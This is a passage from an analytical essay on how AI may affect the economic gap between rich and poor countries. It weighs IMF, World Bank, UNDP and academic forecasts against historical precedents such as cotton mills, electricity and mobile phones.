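According to the paper's summary, advanced economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income countries. But by these figures, the United States gains exactly twice as much, and the other rich regions about 1.6 to 1.7 times as much. "More than twice" fits better if the comparison is with the last row, which is mostly poor countries that the model doesn't cover separately.

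Even in the IMF's optimistic scenario, a country ten times as rich as another would be about 10.3 times as rich after a decade. Between 1985 and 1995, when poor countries were falling behind, a gap of that size grew to about 11 times. The IMF's figures therefore imply a modest widening, much smaller than the great divergence some people fear.

Cerutti and colleagues also modeled halving access for all emerging and low-income countries except China. Those countries lost about 1 percentage point of output on average, and the American gain became more than three times that of low-income countries. When they instead raised each emerging or low-income country's preparedness to the best level in its group, the gap narrowed but did not close.

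These differences depend heavily on the formula. Nobody has shown that a country with half the preparedness score gets half the productivity gain, and a score built from national averages can miss firms that work well in a badly prepared country. The model also has no foreign ownership, so it leaves out profits that American AI companies earn in Kenya or Brazil. That omission probably makes the gap look too small, though competition that made AI very cheap could narrow the gap.

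The World Trade Organization has been more optimistic. In 2025 it estimated that AI could raise incomes in low-income economies by 15 percent by 2040 if they halved their digital infrastructure gap with rich countries and adopted AI more widely. That estimate covers a longer period than the IMF's and depends on a large improvement in infrastructure, so the two aren't directly comparable.

More recent IMF research also treats access as only part of the problem. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, recommend using AI to make technology easier to learn and put into practice, especially in countries below a certain threshold of human capital. They distinguish AI that mostly strengthens skilled workers and capable firms from AI that helps many others adopt technology. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, consider redistribution,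 which can help people who lose out but may make an economy less efficient. How hard that trade-off is depends partly on a country's public finances and the age of its population.

### Factories and export-led growth

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and later China grew rich or much richer by selling manufactured goods abroad. They started with simple goods that needed cheap labour, learned from making them, and moved on to more complicated ones. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that automation will close this route for countries that have not yet taken it. If a robot in Ohio can sew a shirt as cheaply as a worker in Ethiopia, a clothing company has less reason to build its factory in Ethiopia. Korinek and Stiglitz think China's economy has already changed enough for it to be among the winners.

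Africa has the most to lose, because more than half of the growth in the world's labour force up to 2030 is likely to come from there, as Alonso and colleagues note, and many governments had hoped that factories leaving China would employ these workers. Their model may understate the damage, because factories in it contribute no more to growth than other businesses do. If workers and managers learn things in factories that they can't easily learn elsewhere, a country that loses its factories also loses the industries it could later have built with that knowledge.

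The evidence from industrial robots is mixed. The economist Marius Faber compared local labour markets in Mexico and found that employment suffered where firms competed with American industries that were installing robots. Machine operators with little education lost most. But Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that rich-country industries with more robots also bought more from poorer countries, probably because these industries grew and needed more parts and materials. Robots can therefore reduce employment in some towns while total trade grows. Both studies cover machines much less capable than those Korinek and Stiglitz discuss.

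### Call centres, software and remittances

Chatbots threaten office work done for foreign clients sooner than they threaten factory work. India's technology and outsourcing industry employed about 5.8 million people in early 2025, and the Philippines had about 1.8 million in call centres and similar businesses. These jobs pay well by local standards, and much of the work is answering questions and writing code, which AI does well.

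In October 2025 the World Bank reported that South Asian job listings for the occupations AI could most easily replace had fallen by about 20 percent relative to other occupations since ChatGPT's release. This is the clearest early sign of harm, but it measures job listings rather than employment. Technology companies everywhere had also overhired during the pandemic and then cut back, which would have affected many of the same occupations.

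Company figures are just as hard to interpret. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 percent of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the reason. India's technology industry had added more than 100,000 jobs in the previous financial year.

The study of customer-support agents shows how AI could destroy or create such jobs. If agents solve 14 percent more problems an hour and the number of problems stays the same, a company needs about 12 percent fewer agents. But if the AI assistant helps new agents do good work sooner, companies may move more work to countries where experienced staff are scarce. They would no longer have this reason to move work once AI can handle nearly all calls without a person.

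Migrants' earnings are at risk too. People working abroad sent about $685 billion home to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, and in Nepal this money equals roughly a quarter of GDP. Many of these migrants build houses, clean or look after children, which chatbots can't do. If AI made people in rich countries much richer, they might hire more migrants for these jobs, at least until robots could do the work.

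The money migrants send home, called remittances, is more exposed to AI in India than in Nepal because many Indian migrants have office jobs. The United States has overtaken the United Arab Emirates as the largest source of remittances to India, largely because of engineers and other professionals. Worldwide, remittances grew faster in 2024 than in 2023, so AI had not visibly reduced them by then. Any effect would probably take longer to appear in remittances than in job listings, since most migrants who already have work keep sending money home.

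## Arguments for and against extrapolating from earlier technologies

Every forecast of how AI will affect the gap between rich and poor countries relies on past experience to some extent. For example, Latham-Proença based his ten-year delay partly on computers and mobile phones, and the IMF assumed that countries with better networks and skills would gain more, as they often have before.

Forecasters can extrapolate from earlier technologies in two ways. They can extend a trend, reasoning that poor countries have mostly fallen behind since 1800 and will continue to. Or they can identify what delayed an earlier technology and apply the same explanation to a new one. For example, power lines came late to African villages because they cost a lot to build, so anything else that needs expensive construction will probably come late too.

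A forecaster can extend a trend without knowing its causes, but the forecast depends on those causes continuing to work at about the same strength. Transferring a mechanism is harder, because the forecaster has to know what caused the earlier result, show that the same cause applies to AI, and check that nothing new cancels it out. But this method can predict a reversal. Landlines spread slowly in Africa, and anyone who knew only that would have expected the same of mobile phones, but a forecaster who knew that the wires were the obstacle could have expected mobile phones to spread fast.

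### Continuing the trend from four past dates

Suppose four people had forecast the gap between rich and poor countries by continuing the trend they had just lived through:

| Date | Forecast from the trend | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Western incomes grow about 0.6 points a year faster than the rest | They grew about 0.9 points faster until 2000 |
| 1950 | The ratio of average rich to average poor incomes rises from 4.2 in 1960 to 5.1 in 1990 | It rose to 4.5 |
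| 1990 | Poor countries keep falling behind | They were catching up within about 15 years |
| 2015 | A country with a tenth of a rich country's income reaches a fifth by about 2058 | Poor countries fell behind again, on the latest reading |

The first row uses Maddison's figures. The second uses Pritchett's, which have no entry for 1950 and group countries differently. The last two rows rely on regressions by Kremer and his co-authors.

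The forecasts from 1913 and 1950 get the direction right, though one is too low and the other too high. Neither would have helped much in predicting how particular countries would do. Argentina was still relatively rich in 1913, and nothing in Japan's record by 1950 suggested that it would grow by more than 6 percent a year for two decades. The forecasts from 1990 and 2015 get the direction wrong.

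The conclusion about 2015 is provisional because it depends on the essay in which Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian changed their minds. The conclusion fits the World Bank's (2026) statement that developing economies are going through their weakest average growth in three decades, but slow growth in poor countries raises the ratio of rich to poor countries' incomes only if rich countries grow faster.

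These dates make the method look a little worse than it is, because 1990 and 2015 were both near turning points. Someone who predicted divergence in 1880 or 1930 would have been right for decades. But people who ask how AI will affect the gap want to know whether another turning point is coming, and extending a past trend can't predict one.

Extrapolation works better for adoption lags, which have fallen fairly steadily. If Comin and Mestieri's fitted lines kept falling at the same percentage rate, a technology invented in 2012 would take about 9 years to reach a Western country and 10 to reach a non-Western one. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) dates AI's breakthrough to 2012, when the program AlexNet far outperformed its rivals at recognising images. ChatGPT came out ten years later and reached most countries soon afterwards, which fits the trend well.

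Part of that success comes from the choice of starting date. The same paper dates AI's first usable product to GPT-2, a text-writing model from February 2019. From that date, chatbots took about four years to reach the world, less than half the time the trend predicts.

### Five technologies with a shared history

*AI and the Economy* (2026) gives five examples of general-purpose technologies before AI: the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet. Five cases are a small sample to extrapolate from, and they aren't independent. The internet runs on computers, computers run on electricity, and many power stations generate electricity with steam turbines. Much the same countries also led each time. If steam made Britain and the United States rich, and their wealth then let them electrify early, the electricity case adds little evidence beyond the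 steam case.

A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If a pattern has held in s out of n independent cases, and nothing else is known about it, then

chance that it holds next time = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Rich countries as a group had all five technologies first. If these count as five independent cases, the chance that rich countries will also have the next one first is 6/7, or 86 percent. The chance falls to 2/3, or 67 percent, if the five count as a single case because each lead helped to produce the next. Rich countries have been less consistent in pulling ahead afterward, since poor countries were catching up in income for part of the time the internet was spreading.

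Claims that technology is speeding up have the same weakness. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* finds that the time from breakthrough to first usable product fell from fourteen years for electricity to six for computing and six for AI. It treats the 1896 power line from Niagara Falls as electricity's first usable product. But Edison was already selling power from a station in New York in 1882, three years after he demonstrated his lamp, which would make electricity the fastest of the three.

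### Past causes of delay

The case histories of cotton mills, power lines and HIV drugs suggest six causes of delay: cost, infrastructure, skills, secrecy, low wages and weak institutions. Whether these causes apply to AI depends partly on whether a country wants to use AI or build it.

**Cost** kept most Africans from getting HIV drugs until donors funded treatment and Indian manufacturers sold cheaper versions. It is a weaker obstacle to using AI, because anyone with a suitable phone and an internet connection can use a free chatbot, but a much stronger obstacle to building it. The World Bank expects the biggest American AI companies to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, whereas a Bombay merchant could afford a complete set of the best spinning machines.

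**Infrastructure** is hardly an obstacle anymore for a city-dweller with a smartphone, but a village can't use a chatbot until it has power and a signal, so a delay in getting electricity also delays AI. Appel and colleagues note that American farm households got electricity more than 30 years after cities did. In 2024, according to the World Bank, 32 percent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa still had no regular electricity and 68 percent had no consistent internet connection.

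AI differs most from earlier technologies in the skills it requires. In the past, skilled people worked out how to use a new technology in a new place, as British mechanics did in French cotton mills, where the spinning machines could not teach anyone to run them. The economist Anton Korinek suggested to Appel and colleagues that AI might do this work itself and so speed up its own spread. The evidence so far is mixed, since the Kenyan business owners who gained from AI advice were those already doing well. Many people also lack basic computer skills. According to UNDP, only about one in four city-dwellers and fewer than one in five rural people in Asia and the Pacific can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet.

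**Secrecy** protects AI less well than it protected nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a foreign customer overnight, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026. British machine-makers could not shut down a spinning machine once it was in France.

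**Low wages** delay the adoption of labour-saving machines because the labour they save is cheap. This hardly matters for software that costs a few cents per use, like the model in the Nairobi clinics, but it would still matter for robots. Low wages have also helped some poor countries attract foreign factories, and automation could take that advantage away.

Weak institutions are probably as much of an obstacle to adopting AI as they were to adopting earlier technologies. More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, but among the 25 low-income countries only Rwanda had, according to the World Bank. The count is a weak measure of preparation because a published strategy may not be carried out, but it suggests that the governments with the weakest institutions have prepared least for AI.

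Most of the causes of late arrival are therefore weaker for AI, while several causes of low use remain. This suggests that AI will follow the pattern of other recent technologies, which reached poor countries quickly but were used less there. Early World Bank data on ChatGPT fit this pattern. The United States accounted for more than 70 percent of traffic at launch, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half. By April 2025, however, almost a quarter of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with about 5 percent in middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income countries. Because these figures include only internet users, a lack of internet access can't explain the difference.

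### UNDP and the Great Divergence

UNDP argues that new general-purpose technologies caused the Great Divergence and that AI is another technology of this kind. AI is arriving in a very unequal world, in which Singapore's average income is nearly 200 times Afghanistan's. UNDP expects countries with good networks and skilled workers to gain most from AI, a difference it calls the capability gap. It expects countries that can't retrain workers or check the foreign systems they rely on to suffer most from the disruption, which it calls the vulnerability gap. UNDP concludes that without deliberate action, inequality between countries is likely to grow.

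The Great Divergence doesn't fit UNDP's reason for expecting AI to make countries diverge, which is that they start from such unequal positions. UNDP also says there was "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800, so unequal incomes can't have started the Great Divergence. Some other inequality might have, such as Britain's cheap coal or its many skilled mechanics, but then the comparison with AI should be based on those factors.

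The internet is a closer precedent because, like AI, it arrived in a very unequal world, and poor countries still narrowed the gap with rich ones for a while afterwards. UNDP expects AI to reverse the convergence of recent decades, so it needs to explain why AI would have a different effect from the internet.

AI could plausibly take away work that the internet brought to poorer countries. Call centres in the Philippines depend on cheap international connections, and AI can now do part of their work. UNDP names the Philippines and Viet Nam as countries that could lose jobs without having the public money to cushion the loss.

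The World Bank estimates that generative AI threatens 4.5 percent of jobs in poorer countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. UNDP could reply that these figures measure exposure rather than harm. An office worker who loses a job in Denmark gets benefits and retraining, while one in Manila may get neither and may also be supporting relatives in the countryside.

### The World Bank's "decade for a century"

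According to the World Bank, AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The Bank argues that these countries have too few doctors, farm advisers and other experts, and that training enough of them takes generations. AI can supply some of this expertise in three ways. It can do the hardest part of a job, so that people with less training can do the rest. It can let a nurse take over a task from a scarce specialist, such as checking medical images. It can also help existing experts get more done.

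The slogan can't be about income. At 2 percent a year, income grows about sevenfold in a century. Matching that in a decade would require growth of about 22 percent a year, which is faster than in Latham-Proença's fully automated economy, and the Bank does not predict such growth. The claim is more reasonable for particular kinds of expertise. A country that would need decades to train enough radiologists might use AI to screen most of its people for tuberculosis much sooner.

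The Bank attaches a large condition, that governments act quickly to close the gaps in electricity, internet connections, skills and institutions. Closing these gaps is much of what has taken so long in the past. A country that needs 30 years to build a reliable grid and good schools can't get the full benefit of AI in ten.

The Bank's best answer is what it calls small AI, meaning tools designed for places where these things are missing. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than farm advisers did. An Indian tool, Cough Against TB, analyzes the sound of people's coughs to decide who needs a tuberculosis test, and it correctly flagged nine people in ten. But even narrow tools can fail in unfamiliar conditions. One program for detecting eye damage from diabetes rejected more than 20 percent of the photographs that nurses took, because the lighting in their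 clinics differed from that in the images it was trained on.

### Mousa on AI and the mobile phone

Deena Mousa, who writes Under Development, doesn't expect AI to repeat the success of the mobile phone in poor countries. She thinks mobile money worked because it suited local conditions, removed the obstacle that mattered most, and left the gains with the people who used it. She argues that AI mostly fails on all three counts.

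AI doesn't suit conditions in poorer countries well, because it needs electricity, devices and relevant data. In one South African study, a tuberculosis model that had passed tests elsewhere flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays. AI also helps most with office work, but 57 percent of workers in low-income countries work in farming, compared with 3 percent in high-income ones.

AI also does not remove the most important obstacles. About 90 percent of women with breast cancer in the United States survive for five years, compared with about 40 percent in South Africa. Mousa doubts that earlier detection by AI would close much of that gap while chemotherapy drugs are unaffordable and radiotherapy machines are rare. The biggest gains also go to the owners of the best models, who are mostly in the United States and China.

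Optimists reply that if AI is useful enough, somebody will pay for the electricity and networks it needs. Mousa answers that electricity has been useful for 140 years and about 600 million Africans still don't have it. She adds that removing one obstacle achieves little while several others remain, so investors have little reason to start. But mobile phones did lead people to provide some of what the phones needed, such as shops that used generators to charge them.

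A stronger objection to Mousa's test is that the mobile phone would probably have failed it too. In 1995 a sceptic could have said that most African villages had no power, handsets were too expensive, and bad roads and a lack of credit held farmers back more than a lack of phones. M-Pesa, her main example of success, didn't exist until 2007. People may find similarly unexpected uses for AI.

Still, most technologies that reached poor countries didn't turn out like the mobile phone, so it would be risky to assume that AI will. Her argument about ownership also holds despite this objection. A Kenyan company ran M-Pesa, but a Kenyan firm that pays for an American chatbot sends part of the gain abroad.

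### Narayanan and Kapoor on normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades. They call this view "AI as normal technology". They see four stages in how AI affects the economy: researchers improve the model, companies build products with it, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws change to suit. The last stage is the slowest, and a better model does little to shorten it.

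Their main precedent is the electric factory, which Narayanan describes in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Steam-powered factories had one big engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric power source and gained little. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line. This took about 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers.

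Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against mistaking availability for use. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason step by step before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day, according to AI as Normal Technology. And when Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. (A program that fails unpredictably on 30 percent of tasks is much harder to use than one that always fails on the same 30 percent.)

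Effects on employment have also been limited so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on total employment, though other studies found less demand for young workers in some occupations. These findings are consistent with slow change, but also with AI mostly helping people do their existing jobs.

This view offers poor countries some hope, because if every country needs decades to reorganise, having the best model a few months earlier gives little advantage. Narayanan therefore rejects the idea that the first country to reach some AI milestone will collect the economic rewards. But firms and governments in rich countries may reorganise faster, because they have better managers and more money. Differences in use would then widen the gap between rich and poor countries again, as they did in the twentieth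 century.

Some of the evidence for slow AI adoption is out of date. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that ChatGPT took about a year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users, and took this as a sign that its early burst of growth was over. By the end of 2025, UNDP counted 1.2 billion AI users, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about how deeply people and firms change their habits, so this growth doesn't refute it.

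A better objection is that an economy can change without old firms reorganising. A new company can build everything around AI from the start and take old firms' customers. AI systems might also do much of the reorganising. Narayanan replies that many limits lie outside the firm. New medicines, for instance, often need 10 to 15 years of trials, however quickly AI designs them.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis in "AI as Normal Technology" could be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They think that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. Their view therefore gives little guidance on what would happen to poor countries if it were only partly wrong.

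### AI that can do all human work

Some people think history offers no guide to sufficiently advanced AI. Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that people may soon build an AI system that can develop its own successor. This would start a process of self-improvement that "would utterly transform the economy and the broader world". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he knows the technology unusually well but also has an interest in people believing it is powerful.

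The strongest argument against extrapolating from earlier technologies is that every earlier machine needed workers. Cotton mills needed spinners, and even electric factories needed mechanics and managers. Owners had to hire someone, and poor countries could offer cheap labour. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) argues that full or nearly full automation would end this dependence, so rich countries, which once exploited people in the global South for their labour, could bypass them.

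The same paper also describes a hopeful path, in which AI improves government and reduces corruption so much that where people live stops mattering. It presents a middle path as most plausible, in which street traders and small farmers carry on much as they do now but are increasingly cut off from the credit, insurance and logistics that AI systems manage. That could last a long time, because no sudden crisis would force anyone to act.

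A lack of precedent is not itself a reason to expect the worst, because if the past can't guide us, it can't show that poor countries will lose either. The past is still partly relevant. Robots would need metal, land and electricity, as earlier machines did, and poor countries own a good deal of the metal and land. The argument that AI lacks a precedent also relies on mechanisms that economists already understand, such as owners hiring fewer workers when machines become cheaper.

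### Conclusions that depend on the kind of AI

If AI remains an ordinary general-purpose technology, people's work will continue to limit what it can produce, because human thinking will stay essential and scarce. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models how AI affects inequality among people, not countries. In its model, if AI is only a tool, inequality rises at first, while a few people earn a lot from AI, and then falls back towards its earlier level as AI's share of income shrinks. If AI is transformative, wages shrink towards nothing compared with income from capital, and inequality necessarily rises. It might fall again later if people kept a separate economy running alongside the automated one.

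Several hopeful conclusions about poor countries depend on the tool version. One is that countries can gain a lot by using AI well without owning any of it, as the United States did with European technologies. Another is that better schooling will help a country catch up, because educated people adopt technology sooner. A third is that followers have decades to adapt, which assumes that people have to do the reorganising.

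The main lesson of the field experiments would also no longer apply under full automation. In Kenya and Nigeria, AI advice often achieved little because clinicians couldn't tell when to follow it. A machine that treated patients itself would avoid that problem, though the clinic would still need drugs and electricity.

Delay is a worry in either case, but a delay of the same length leaves a country much further behind if the leading economies grow at 18 percent a year instead of 2. The quick arrival of chatbots is little reassurance, because they run on phones that people already own. An automated economy needs power stations, robots and factories, which have always taken longer to reach poor countries.

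Ownership would matter far more under full automation than it does with earlier technologies. People who own no part of an ordinary technology can still earn wages by working with it. If machines did nearly all the work, a country would need to own some of them, tax them, or sell the minerals and energy they use to earn income.
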